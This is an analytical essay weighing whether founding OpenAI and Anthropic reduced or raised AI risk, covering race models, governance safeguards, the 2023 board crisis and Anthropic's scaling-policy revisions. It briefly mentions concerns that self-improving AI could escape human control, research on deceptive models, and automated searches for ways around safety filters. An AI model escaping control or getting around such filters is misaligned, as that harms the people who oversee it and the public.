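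Szilárd stayed and tried to change the policy. In March 1945 he drafted another letter for Einstein to sign, asking Roosevelt to meet Szilárd, but Roosevelt died before it reached him. In July, two months after Germany surrendered, Szilárd organised a petition that 70 of the project's scientists signed. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the terms of surrender and had refused them. They also warned that if rival powers had such weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in constant danger of destruction. The petition never got through the chain of command to Truman. Even if it had, he could have ignored it, because the bombs were nearly ready and the project needed little more from the scientists.

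The government had reasons to continue that didn't depend on Germany. It was still at war with Japan, and in the view of Popp and colleagues, the project had become too large and expensive to stop by 1944. Whether or not those reasons were good, they were not the ones that had persuaded Rotblat to help.

Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing". Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) quotes him as calling the first letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. But he couldn't have known this in 1939, and if Wellerstein is right, doing nothing would have changed little. He had more reason to expect to lose any say in what followed. In July 1940, less than a year after he signed the letter, the army refused him security clearance, and he never worked on the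 Manhattan Project.

Szilárd and Einstein had no power to stop the project, and the chance that anyone else would end it when the German threat disappeared was close to zero. The break-even chance of a German bomb in the invented example was therefore 23%, not 3%. While the government still needs them, scientists in their position can ask for better terms, such as the appointment of someone to check whether the rival exists, with the authority to halt the work if it doesn't. If the government refuses, as a government at war probably will, they should judge the project as one that will continue whatever they learn. The letter was still defensible on that stricter test, because a bomb in Hitler's hands alone could have been far worse than an early arms race. The much larger commitment of late 1942 is harder to defend, since by then Peierls had evidence that there was probably no race.

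## Founding OpenAI to keep AI safe

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders thought powerful AI was coming and didn't want Google to build it first. Google owed much of its lead to DeepMind, a London company it had bought, and people worried about AI had helped start DeepMind too.

In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues were looking for money to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, becoming the first major investor in Hassabis's company, DeepMind. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he might have met him without Yudkowsky's help. About two years later, Hassabis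 warned Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, that intelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk hadn't thought of this, and he invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

DeepMind's founders believed they could protect the world because they understood the risks. When large companies began bidding for AI researchers, the founders decided they had to sell. They asked for a ban on military use of their technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused these terms, so they sold to Google. The board met once, in August 2015, and Musk, a member, concluded that it was "basically bullshit", according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*.

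### Altman's argument to Musk

*OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* collects many of the founders' emails, which became public when Musk later sued OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the programme that followed the Einstein–Szilárd letter, with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. A month later he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use it in unclear cases, and Musk agreed.

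The plan for OpenAI came before the quarrel popularly said to have started it, if Metz and colleagues have the date right. They place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, two months after Altman's email. Larry Page, then head of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds, which may have hardened Musk's resolve. Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces part of the idea to conversations between Altman and Thiel about DeepMind's progress.

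The founders wrote much less about how the plan could do harm. Their draft launch announcements warned only that the outcome was uncertain and the pay was low, the risks of a plan with a capped downside. In September 2017, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed hubristic.

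Altman's argument works only if five things are true:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not the new laboratory exists.
2. Google is likely to be first, and that would be worse than the alternative.
3. The new laboratory has a real chance of beating Google.
4. It will be more careful than Google, and will stay that way.
5. Its arrival won't make everyone else hurry.

There was good evidence that AI progress didn't depend on Altman and Musk. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who stopped the auction at $44 million. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. But even if AGI was going to arrive "anyway", a new laboratory could make it arrive sooner. If it arrives three years sooner, everyone has three years less to prepare. Any group that trusts itself more than the current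 leader can also make the same argument for founding a laboratory. As with the unilateralist's curse, the group that acts on it will tend to be the one that thinks most highly of itself.

The reasons for distrusting Google were weaker. Musk disliked Page's views and feared what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In February 2016 he wrote that the chance of DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. But Hassabis had alerted Musk to the danger and had insisted on an oversight board. The board hardly met, which was a good reason for concern, but nobody in the published emails proposed strengthening it instead of launching a rival.

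By 2018 Musk no longer believed that OpenAI could compete. In December he put its chance of being relevant, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI did change dramatically and became relevant, and he was right about the money. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, had warned that January of a problem worse than irrelevance. He said that a laboratory that publishes its research but can't compete "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy each advance and use it on a larger scale.

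### Why one more competitor can make everyone less careful

Two years before OpenAI began, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

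A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care which of them wins when e = 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such win is worth s·e more than losing to a rival. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams cut their precautions until the gain equals the cost:

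s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

An extra rival makes a team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. The team still gains as much by cutting corners, so it has more reason to do so. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2 and e = 1. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners, so its risk is zero.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
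|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes a disaster more likely. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, with its safety equal to the lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety of 0.9, but one that is only 0.1 ahead takes almost no precautions. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones gamble, so the danger comes mainly from races in which every team is weak. But if enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. If skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can even reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be strong.

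A new entrant does less harm if there are already many serious rivals. In the right-hand column, the second team adds 42 percentage points to the risk, while the fifth adds about 6. Someone who thinks Google was alone in 2015 should therefore be far more worried about the founding of OpenAI than someone who also counts Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as serious competitors.

Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 also reduces the risk with two fully informed teams, from 42% to 23%. The founders were in effect arguing that enmity was high, since their whole case was that a victory for Google would be a disaster or close to one. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

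The model leaves out that real companies can sign agreements, obey laws and learn from small accidents, and that some precautions make a product better. It also gives every team the same attitude to risk, whereas OpenAI's founders hoped to be more careful than the rest. But a team that refuses to cut corners still lowers its score by doing so, so it can expect to win only if it is much more capable than its rivals.

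Some invented numbers illustrate how much more careful OpenAI had to be. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe without OpenAI is 20%, that OpenAI has a one-in-three chance of winning, and that its presence raises the risk from any other winner to 25%. Founding OpenAI then reduces the overall risk only if its own risk is below 10%, half of what Google's would have been. If the race raises the others' risk to 30%, even a perfectly safe OpenAI only breaks even. If OpenAI has a 0% chance of being relevant, as Musk estimated, founding it has no benefit to offset the harm.

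### The safeguards

The founders tried to build in limits. In November 2015 Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He had also proposed making researchers' financial rewards "uncorrelated to what they build", so that nobody would get rich by taking risks.

The need for money weakened these limits. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman objected that this would let him become the AI dictator that OpenAI was supposed to prevent. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Musk left the board in February 2018.

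In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control, and only members without a financial stake could vote where profit and mission conflicted. But employees could now own a share of the company, so their rewards depended on what they built. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In October 2022, when Musk complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman replied that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

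Openness was meant to keep any one company from controlling AI. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that releasing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", so less than a month after the launch the founders privately regarded openness as temporary. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Altman now thinks those fears were overblown but credits them with leading to the company's policy of gradual release, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*. Dropping full openness was probably right, because publication helps careless rivals catch up, and in the race model a smaller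 lead means less caution. But secrecy concentrates power, and without openness, protection against that depended almost entirely on the board.

OpenAI's boldest safeguard was a promise in its April 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success. In the model, this commitment sets e to zero for a rival that OpenAI trusts, and removes the reason to cut corners against it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and safe enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

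In April 2026 Altman published new principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out that they don't mention stepping aside to help a competitor. Willison (2026) found the old charter still in place, but in June OpenAI (2026) said that the new principles guide its work. A small laboratory that expects to lose gives up little by promising to help a competitor, but the promise would matter most when a company has investors and a good chance of winning, and keeping it would then mean giving up much more.

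### A seat on the board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then run by Holden Karnofsky, tried to make OpenAI safer from the inside. It recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It had doubts about OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI was a positive force and whether its own involvement was helping. It justified the grant's size by saying it was willing to pay for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

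This is a careful form of "worth a try", with a date for checking the results. But the published reasoning left out the risk that the grant might speed up AI or make a risky project look respectable. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, raised the second problem within weeks, arguing that OpenAI's real gain was acceptance as a safety venture. The grant page disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who both advised Open Philanthropy.

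The money probably made little difference to the race. OpenAI already existed and had other backers, and Microsoft's investment two years later was more than thirty times as large. Still, the grant was major by the standards of 2017, given that R&D World puts Musk's total contribution at about $38 million. The effect of the board seat is harder to judge, because board discussions are private and Karnofsky left before the board used its strongest power.

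### November 2023

The board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Director Helen Toner later testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single thing, Newsday reported. Sutskever, also a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A third director, Tasha McCauley, said the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it. Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to the press report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

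The most specific evidence about safety came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She didn't believe him. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and told the court he regretted the "misunderstandings".

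Within days, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to quit, and the board took Altman back. Some employees had motives besides greed. According to a press report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed the staff letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Most employees had probably not heard the accounts that the directors and Murati later gave under oath.

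During the 2017 negotiations, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought a company on course for AGI would matter more than any individual. In 2023 Musk turned out to be right. The board had legal control of OpenAI, but the staff could walk out and Microsoft supplied much of the computing power. The directors could have let the organisation collapse, but the work would have continued elsewhere. During the crisis they reportedly asked Amodei, by then head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, about merging the two companies, but he declined. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining forces with a safety-minded competitor.

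According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had dissolved both of its long-term safety teams.

### The restructuring and the trial

In October 2025, OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit business, and the non-profit's board lost sole control over it. Around the same time, the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, which was the sixth change in nine years by Gioino's count (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026).

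Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. One of his paid experts, law professor David Schizer, testified that the non-profit gave up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the non-profit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission the non-profit couldn't afford. That is a fair answer to a complaint about money, but the founders had wanted a non-profit that could refuse to release a dangerous system, and a large stake doesn't restore that power. The stake also gives the non-profit a reason to want the business to grow.

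On 18 May 2026 the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither ruled on whether the founders had broken their promises. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and pledged to appeal (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He owns a competing AI company, so he was not a neutral guardian of the mission. Even so, the case should worry donors who rely on a charity's founding terms. The time limit was three years, but OpenAI's structure changed in steps over a decade. When changes are that gradual, the time limit may expire before the harm is obvious, and a donor who sues at the first step has little harm to point to.

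### Did OpenAI speed up the race or improve it?

Critics believe that OpenAI accelerated a dangerous race. Their best evidence is that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard, and Google's share price was down 11% three months later. The competition for staff had started by OpenAI's launch in 2015, when DeepMind prepared large counteroffers and OpenAI responded by raising each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 a year. People who left OpenAI also founded more competitors, including Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and each group could have repeated Altman's argument with OpenAI in Google's place.

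Defenders answer that the race was coming anyway and that OpenAI put people who understood the risks at the front of it. The 2012 auction and Google's invention of the transformer support the first claim. For the second, they can point out that some of the people who built OpenAI's early language models also worked on training AI with human feedback and on understanding its inner workings. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026 on safety grounds. Even Campbell, a critic, thought OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. But xAI is a weak comparison, because Musk might never have started it if OpenAI hadn't existed.

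Both sides could be right. OpenAI may have brought powerful AI forward by two years and also made the leading company more careful than Google would have been. Several kinds of evidence would show which effect was larger:

- **Google's plans before ChatGPT.** If Google had already scheduled a public chatbot for 2023, OpenAI hurried it by months. If its executives had decided to keep the technology in the laboratory, the difference could be years.
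- **Spending.** A sharp rise in what all companies spent on training after November 2022, compared with the earlier trend, would support the critics. A continuation of the trend would support the defenders.
- **Care.** Records of how long each company tested its models before release, and how many people it assigned to safety, would show whether competition reduced precautions or whether rivals copied OpenAI's better habits.
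- **Sacrifice.** The defenders need cases where OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage that an ordinary company in its position would have kept.

The trial produced little of this because the lawyers argued about promises to donors, not about what Google would have done. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case on speed, since Google reacted quickly and visibly to ChatGPT. The defenders are probably right that some race was coming, but they have yet to show that OpenAI was careful enough, compared with Google, to make up for the lost time. OpenAI has weakened its safeguards, which makes that harder to believe.

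The founders could have predicted trouble with the safeguards, even though they couldn't have predicted ChatGPT. The race model was already public, and Musk had sat on the safety board of DeepMind, a company that needed a rich partner. He thought the board worthless four months before he helped to launch OpenAI.

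## Founding Anthropic to change how the industry behaves

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2021. Amodei had helped lead the work on OpenAI's early language models. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) divides the founders' reasoning into two arguments. The first is that powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful people built it, so careful people should be among the leaders. The second is that, once there, they could make their competitors more careful too. The first argument repeats Altman's case for OpenAI. Unlike the first, the second means Anthropic could do good without winning the race.

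Amodei calls Anthropic's attempt to change how the industry behaves the "Race to the Top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract the best researchers, so rivals have to match those practices. Detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

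He also uses the right baseline, saying the founders thought they could reduce the total risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He admits that the plan has a built-in drawback. A leading company can do more to push its rivals to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

A simple test sets the two effects against each other. Suppose that someone else builds the decisive system. Copied safety methods cut the risk from that system by a fraction s, and the extra hurry raises it by a fraction h. Founding Anthropic then lowers the risk if

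(1 − s) × (1 + h) < 1

If the copied methods cut the risk by 20%, founding Anthropic does good unless rivals speeding up raises the risk by more than 25%. If the methods cut it by only 5%, an increase of about 5% is enough to cancel the benefit. So the case for founding Anthropic depends on how much rivals copied and how much they sped up.

### Did rivals copy its practices?

Anthropic's best example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to give serious help with, say, making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success. It adds that some companies now use filters like its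 own to block dangerous questions about biology, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks by law.

Dubach offers another explanation, that the companies were all responding to the same pressure from governments. The dates partly support this. Before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce one. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had also helped develop the idea and was recommending it to the whole industry.

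Still, Anthropic published first, when no law required it to, and both rivals chose the same if-then structure. Anthropic probably gave companies and governments a working model to copy and caused the frameworks to appear some months earlier. It is much less likely that its rivals would have published nothing without its example.

It is harder to say how much the copying reduced risk, because a framework only helps if the company keeps to it even when that is difficult. Companies can also copy each other in loosening their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and ten months later Anthropic made a similar change. Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread between companies. Based on the evidence up to May 2026, he thought capabilities were probably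 spreading faster.

The timing also bears on whether Anthropic needed to lead. In September 2023 its best model was behind OpenAI's GPT-4, so rivals copied its most influential practice even though it was not ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic could run its race to the top from second place, without racing to build the most powerful AI. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully than leading. To justify the acceleration that leading brings, he would need examples of practices that rivals adopted only after Anthropic had pulled ahead.

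### Did Claude 3 make others hurry?

Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, months after ChatGPT. Many of its supporters expected it to keep following the leading companies without pushing them to move faster, and some recalled its executives saying it would. Some supporters felt misled in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests.

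The release could have done harm even if Anthropic had misled no one, most directly by leading OpenAI to release its next model sooner. To release it three months sooner, OpenAI would probably have had to cut product testing and safety testing, because it could hardly cut training when the new model had to beat Claude 3. Cutting safety tests on one model might not be dangerous, but it could become a habit by the time a dangerous model arrived. Critics also feared that OpenAI would move money and computing power from safety research to capabilities.

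Defenders answered that OpenAI learned little from Claude 3, because GPT-4 was already a year old and Google had announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023. The later record mostly supports them. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, but one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it was watching Google. GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. If Claude 3 sped anyone up, it was probably by a few months at most.

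That verdict doesn't apply to 2026. Claude 3 only caught up with the other leaders, whereas by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). There was no earlier release by a rival to make Anthropic's own less important. Anthropic's AI also helps it build better AI. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement from an AI safety organisation, cites the company's stock market filing, which discloses that Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code. It also cites a METR report as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI to build AI has sped up development by a factor of nearly two. This period is therefore a better guide than Claude 3 to how much Anthropic has accelerated the field.

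### Did its own promises hold?

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't provide the safeguards that its next model needed. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still had this promise at its centre and described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

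Anthropic keeps a public list of the revisions, and the table gives the main ones.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Safeguards for each level of capability, and a pause if they aren't ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Evaluations every six months instead of every three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for helping states' weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
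| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Promise to pause dropped; public goals and regular risk reports added |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | AI research threshold clarified; company states that it remains free to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Trustees can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised |

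Some of the early changes were harmless. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the risk minimal, and few companies volunteer such lapses. The change of May 2025 is more troubling because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. The revised standard excluded more of the employees who might steal a model from the threats it had to protect against.

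Version 3.0 was a far bigger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It commits to the stricter measures only where it can be confident that its competitors are taking them too.

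Anthropic had other reasons. The thresholds turned out to be vague. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable governments. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation.

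The argument against pausing alone is strong, but the 2013 race model already contained it, so Anthropic could have made it in 2023. If the founders believed that a pause made sense only when others paused too, they could have written that condition into the first version. They made the promise without it, and employees and policymakers relied on that promise. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it stops and reckless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

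According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued for the change. He thinks the specific commitments, made before he joined Anthropic, were a mistake from the start, and he prefers ambitious goals. His view is consistent with his doubts about option value, since a company that binds itself early may choose the wrong commitments. But outsiders can check a promise more easily than a goal, and a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met one of its goals nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters, and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders it pays to do the same. This work is useful, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a safety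 goal required it to give up its lead.

The threshold for AI research will be a better test. Anthropic will consider it met if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its latest model was below the research threshold then in force, but said that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. It published version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later. By the autumn it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the new threshold, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Once it does, Anthropic plans to improve security, record all important development work, test Claude's behaviour, and have outsiders review its risk reports. These are real precautions,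 but the old policy would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop.

Anthropic has kept other commitments despite serious consequences. When the US Department of Defense wanted it to relax its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Dubach reports that in March 2026 a judge temporarily blocked the department's action and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The overall record suggests that Anthropic is more willing to give up customers for its principles than to give up its place in the AI race.

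### The critics' case

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Center for AI Safety announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories don't all want the same alternative. Soares wants to stop the race, Guillaume Verdon is known for wanting AI to develop faster, and Igor Babuschkin runs a different AI company.

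The critics' most specific charge concerns what Anthropic told investors. The Future of Life Institute points out that the company warned publicly in 2023 about using AI to speed up AI research, yet promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" in a leaked investor presentation from the same year. Anthropic was offering to build the technology, and it needed the money to compete, which weakens any reply that it was taking the risk seriously by studying it.

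Anthropic's reputation can also do harm directly. Some researchers who would refuse to do capabilities work at OpenAI or Google help make Claude more capable, because they believe it is good for the world if Anthropic leads. If they are wrong, the "race to the top" has led the people most likely to avoid capabilities work to do it.

Adding another leading company also makes it harder to agree on a pause in AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause on condition that several leading companies from different countries all stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. Any one of those companies could therefore block it. Suppose that OpenAI and Google each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that both agreed would be 64%, and adding a third company that was just as willing would lower the chance of a pause to 51%. Even a third company that was certain to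 agree would leave the chance at 64%, unless it also changed the others' minds. If Anthropic were 95% likely to agree and its example raised the other two to 85% each, the chance would be 69%.

Anthropic can make a pause more likely only by persuading its rivals, and it may not be willing to pause itself. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down and says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be made safe. By then there were also strong Chinese developers, and a pause would need their agreement whether or not Anthropic existed. The founding is therefore a smaller obstacle to a pause than the example suggests, but only because a pause would be difficult anyway.

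### A world with OpenAI and Google but no Anthropic

The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI and Google would still have been competing without Anthropic, so the present shouldn't be compared with a world in which nobody races. On Karnofsky's view, less cautious companies would also have taken much of the money and talent. There might have been less research on how models deceive people, weaker cooperation with government testers, and no large company that admitted how dangerous its product could become. Anthropic sped up AI, but it may have sped up safety work more, so the speedup alone doesn't show that it made the world worse.

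This is the right way to argue, but more than one baseline is possible. The seven founders might have stayed at OpenAI, which would have made it stronger and perhaps more careful. Dubach reports that OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive in November 2023 and that he turned it down. A safety-minded successor might have changed the leading company more than any rival could. But the board made the offer to someone who had already proved he could run such a company, and the board soon lost its fight with the staff.

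The reply was also stronger when Anthropic was smaller. A company that follows the leaders can say that similar models would have existed without it, since someone else has already built them, but a leader can't say this about the months or years by which it is ahead. And if Anthropic is powerful enough to change how its rivals behave, it is also powerful enough to make them hurry, so it can't take credit for changing their behavior while claiming that they would have hurried anyway.

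The founders have the stronger argument for the period up to about 2024, because the frameworks spread and there is little sign that Claude made anyone move much faster. By 2026 the critics have the stronger argument, because Anthropic is helping to set the pace, it has dropped its clearest promise to stop, and nobody has shown that its rivals' precautions have improved enough to make up for the lost time. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access to its work, and its rivals may do the same. If they do, and if the evaluators can prevent a dangerous release, the founders could again have the stronger argument.

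### Who could undo it now

Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million in 2021. Its stock market launch, at $83 a share, and a private sale of shares raised about $119.5 billion, almost a thousand times as much as the 2021 round (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's costs also mean it has to keep selling better models. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, reports losses of more than $80 billion this year and plans for investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

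The founders can resign, but even closing Anthropic would not return the industry to where it was in 2020. Its researchers would take their methods to competitors, and its customers would move there too. The AI race might continue as fast as before, with fewer cautious people in charge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission alongside profit, and it has trustees to protect that mission. But OpenAI's board had stronger legal powers in 2023 and still couldn't use them against its staff and main investor.

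The founders can still change how fast the company moves. On 30 November, eleven days after trading was due to begin, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Shareholders evidently did not prevent this. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a pause in releases may be a smaller sacrifice, and slow the race less, than it seems.

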